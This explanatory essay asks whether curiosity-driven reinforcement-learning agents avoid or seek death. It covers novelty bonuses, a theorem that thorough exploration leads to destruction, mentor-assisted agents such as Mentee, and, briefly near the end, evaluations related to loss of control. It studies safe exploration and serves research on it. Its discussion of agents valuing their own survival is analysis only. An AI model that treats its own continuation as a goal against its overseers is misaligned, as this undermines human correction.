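Even an agent that is certain the pit is deadly may enter it if it gives little weight to future rewards or if its surroundings no longer offer much novelty.

| What the agent expects after the pit | Discount factor | Bonus per step for staying | Value of the pit | Value of staying | Choice |
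|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exploring | 0.99 | 0.05 | 6.95 | 5 | Enters |
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.05 | 2 | 5 | Stays |
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.5 | Enters |
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | Enters |

The bonus for staying in the same surroundings can shrink quickly. If it is 1/√n after n steps, it is 0.05 after 400 steps and 0.02 after 2,500. An Atari agent running at the usual speed takes less than three minutes to reach 2,500 steps, and at that point the pit is worth as much as staying.

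### Would a curious agent protect itself?

The strongest objection to the argument is that permanent death ends all future novelty, so a far-sighted curious agent should protect itself. Ring and Orseau argued this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* for an idealised agent that seeks knowledge. The agent's program is part of its environment, which can alter or delete it. The agent aims to rule out as many theories of the world as possible by some distant future step. It needs an intact program to do this, so it tries to survive, and the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". It still has reason to explore, because staying intact teaches it nothing, whereas an agent that aims only to survive stops exploring in some environments.

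Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, gave a mathematical version of the objection. Their agent maximises the variety of its future:

V = expected sum over t of γᵗ [α H(actions) + β H(outcomes)]

H is entropy, the measure of variety used earlier, and α and β are weights. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so both entropies are zero from then on. An agent that chooses evenly among nine moves gets ln 9, or about 2.2, per step from its actions alone. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, this adds up to a discounted total of about 220 if the agent stays alive, compared with zero if it is dead.

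In one simulation, the agent lived in four rooms with food in each and used one unit of energy at every step. It travelled through all four rooms, but headed almost straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extended the method to agents that can observe only part of their situation, and found that they too switched between exploring and seeking food.

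These agents differ from RND in two ways that help them survive. Their reward for variety doesn't fade with experience, so a room keeps its value as it becomes familiar. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also calculated the agent's policy from a full description of its world, so it didn't have to learn that running out of energy was final.

A novelty bonus that never runs out can also give an agent a reason to stay alive. *Never Give Up* (2020) describes a maze where touching a wall ends the episode and the walls change colour at random at every step. An agent that treats each colour pattern as new can keep earning the bonus by moving back and forth between two squares, so it has a reason to avoid the walls but no reason to explore the maze.

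The objection is sound if the agent can predict its death, gives enough weight to the distant future and expects no reward after death, but each of these conditions can fail.

An agent with one life can't learn from its own death, so any prediction that an action will kill it has to come from another source. Such a prediction can be fragile, since the ideal agent AIXI becomes more confident that it won't die with every risk it survives. Martin and colleagues point out that AIXI can keep believing that jumping off a cliff may be fatal, but only if it never jumps.

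Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a path is safe and a 50 per cent chance that each step on it carries a 1 per cent risk of death. If the path is dangerous, the agent has only a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 steps. If it survives them, its estimate of the probability that the path is dangerous falls from 50 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. A curious agent that explores many slightly dangerous places could lose its caution in this way.

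A novelty bonus may also fail to lead an agent to the information it needs. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, an agent can inspect an alarm or keep a varied display running. Inspecting the alarm adds little variety to what the agent sees, so a count-based bonus favours the display over the alarm if the agent looks far enough ahead.

Giving weight to the distant future matters most when the harm is delayed. A poison that takes a minute to work would hardly deter an agent with RND's usual discount factor for novelty, because a loss that far away is discounted to almost nothing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found a related effect when they made one of four rooms move the agent at random. Agents rewarded for varied outcomes sought out that room or avoided it, depending on their discount factor.

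An agent's estimate of what follows death depends on its training. If an RND agent was trained with a novelty return that continues past game over, its value estimates would at first still include the novelty of a new game after death, even in a world without resets.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) raises a deeper problem for agents that seek variety. In a physically realistic model, death increases entropy because it breaks down the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Death therefore "ought to be *attractive*" to such agents unless their designers have separated them from their environment in advance. For example, if an agent's remains could be in any of 1,000 equally likely arrangements at each step, their entropy would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9, compared with ln 9, or about 2.2, for the living agent's nine moves. A robot might face this problem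 in practice if its camera kept sending unfamiliar pictures after it had fallen into a river.

### The theorem about thorough exploration

Exploration can kill an agent even if it isn't attracted to danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* for agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments have rewards between 0 and 1, may contain traps and needn't have resets.

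An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the value of the agent's policy from that point on, and V*(h) is the value of the best possible policy from the same point. An agent caught in a trap where every action is equally bad therefore counts as optimal. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between the two values, averaged over time, goes to zero.

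The theorem applies if the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1, which would mean near-perfect rewards forever. Under this condition, any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, such opportunities may continue but must become too rare to count as regular.

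If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would normally lose many other abilities before it lost the ability to destroy itself. For instance, an autopilot that can't crash the plane has probably lost control of it.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it has pressed a red button ten times and never presses it again. Another possible environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh press, then gives perfect rewards forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart without pressing again, and it has to do well in both. Since it doesn't get near-perfect rewards without the button, it would fall short forever in the second environment if it stopped, so it has to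 keep pressing.

Small risks add up, as with repeated jumps over a skull. If each press has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is at most 37 per cent after 1,000 presses and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero with more presses. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this many presses would take, so the agent could last a very long time.

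The agents in the theorem seek only external reward and explore because they might otherwise miss some, so their destruction is an accident. RND instead rewards unfamiliar screens directly, which can make approaching danger rewarding. But an RND agent doesn't have to try everything, and it may stay beside a skull without ever learning to save its keys. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the RND agent or explain why it danced.

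The theorem does cover BayesExp and Inq, which have something closer to curiosity. They explore when they expect an experience to change their beliefs about which environment they are in. RND may treat each new frame of television static as unfamiliar, but these agents would learn nothing from it once they knew that the static was random.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. AIXI is one such agent, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. At first, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it concludes that the action will probably never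 give a reward. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries it again and may miss the higher reward.

Wei Dai asked in a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal* why its result wasn't a reason to build agents like AIXI. Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its initial beliefs, and that almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of beliefs. He thought an uncertain agent must either give up knowledge or risk destruction.

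Cohen's advice there is "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted agent explore instead. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, disagreed in part, arguing that an agent with a good model of the world can explore things it is unsure about if it is confident that they won't do permanent harm, as people do when they try a new food. Constrained methods such as ActSafe work on a similar principle.

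### Asking for help instead

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor explore for it. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The researchers prove that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

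Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid where an agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

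Mentee is only as safe as its mentor while it explores. It can still destroy itself when acting alone if it wrongly predicts that a deadly action will be rewarding. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim only that its exploration is safe.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the algorithm can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

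In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this to agents that also have to earn reward. In their example, an agent must choose between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, no agent can tell which is which. They also criticise asymptotic optimality for counting an agent as successful even after it has made the wrong choice.

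Their agent asks the mentor for help when its situation differs too much from those it knows. The proof assumes that knowledge transfers between similar situations and becomes less reliable as the situations become less similar. The agent never has to try a fatal action to learn that it is fatal, and needs no resets.

Plaut and colleagues treat unfamiliarity as a reason for caution, whereas a novelty bonus rewards an agent for seeking it out. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) took the cautious approach before RND existed. It defined risk by what an agent does and doesn't know, and applied the idea to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business. In principle, the same measure of novelty could be used to attract an agent to a pit or to make it ask for help first.

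### How safety researchers have used these cases

The skull-dancing appears to have played little part in AI safety research, and the main arguments about dangerous exploration don't depend on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), published two years before the RND paper, warned that badly chosen actions could destroy an agent or leave it trapped. It said that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger, because they either act at random or assume the best about untried actions. It also warned that an agent running a power grid could fail in very many ways.

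The clearest exaggerations of the game cases come from outside safety research. Quartz reported deliberate deaths that the study it covered doesn't describe, and Fickinger's team inferred deaths from low scores, even in a game where the player can't die.

The 2020 theorem is easier to overstate, partly because its title suggests that curiosity itself kills the agent. Cohen recommended it as a source for the claim that exploration is dangerous, and it supports that claim for agents that must eventually perform optimally in every computable environment. It doesn't show that a novelty bonus makes agents seek death, or that a more modest explorer is doomed.

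In the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that agents which keep inventing new behaviour could become unpredictable and hard to control. They name curiosity-driven learning as one source of recent progress in AI. Their argument concerns systems that change beyond what their designers expected, which is a different problem from an agent that returns to a skull.

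Developers have also used curiosity bonuses to train language models. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers that are surprising by the model's own predictions, but caps the bonus relative to the ordinary reward. Without a cap, the model might learn to produce unusual but poor answers. The cap resembles the balance between score and novelty in the games, but a bad answer during training does no lasting harm, so we can learn little about catastrophes from this method.

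At least one language model showed too little curiosity in a recent test. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) gave an agent a computing task and placed a file containing the solution in its environment. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, interacted with the file in about 37 per cent of attempts, compared with 95 per cent when its instructions told it to run the file. Making the model's output more random had almost no effect. Stronger models may behave differently, but the result suggests that language-model agents may not share the habits of agents trained on a novelty bonus.

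*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a more direct test. It gives leading models multiple-choice questions that require weighing exploration of something unknown against safety. The answers can show whether a model's stated preference is to explore even when that is less safe. To find out whether a novelty reward causes such a preference, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the reward and compare their behaviour.
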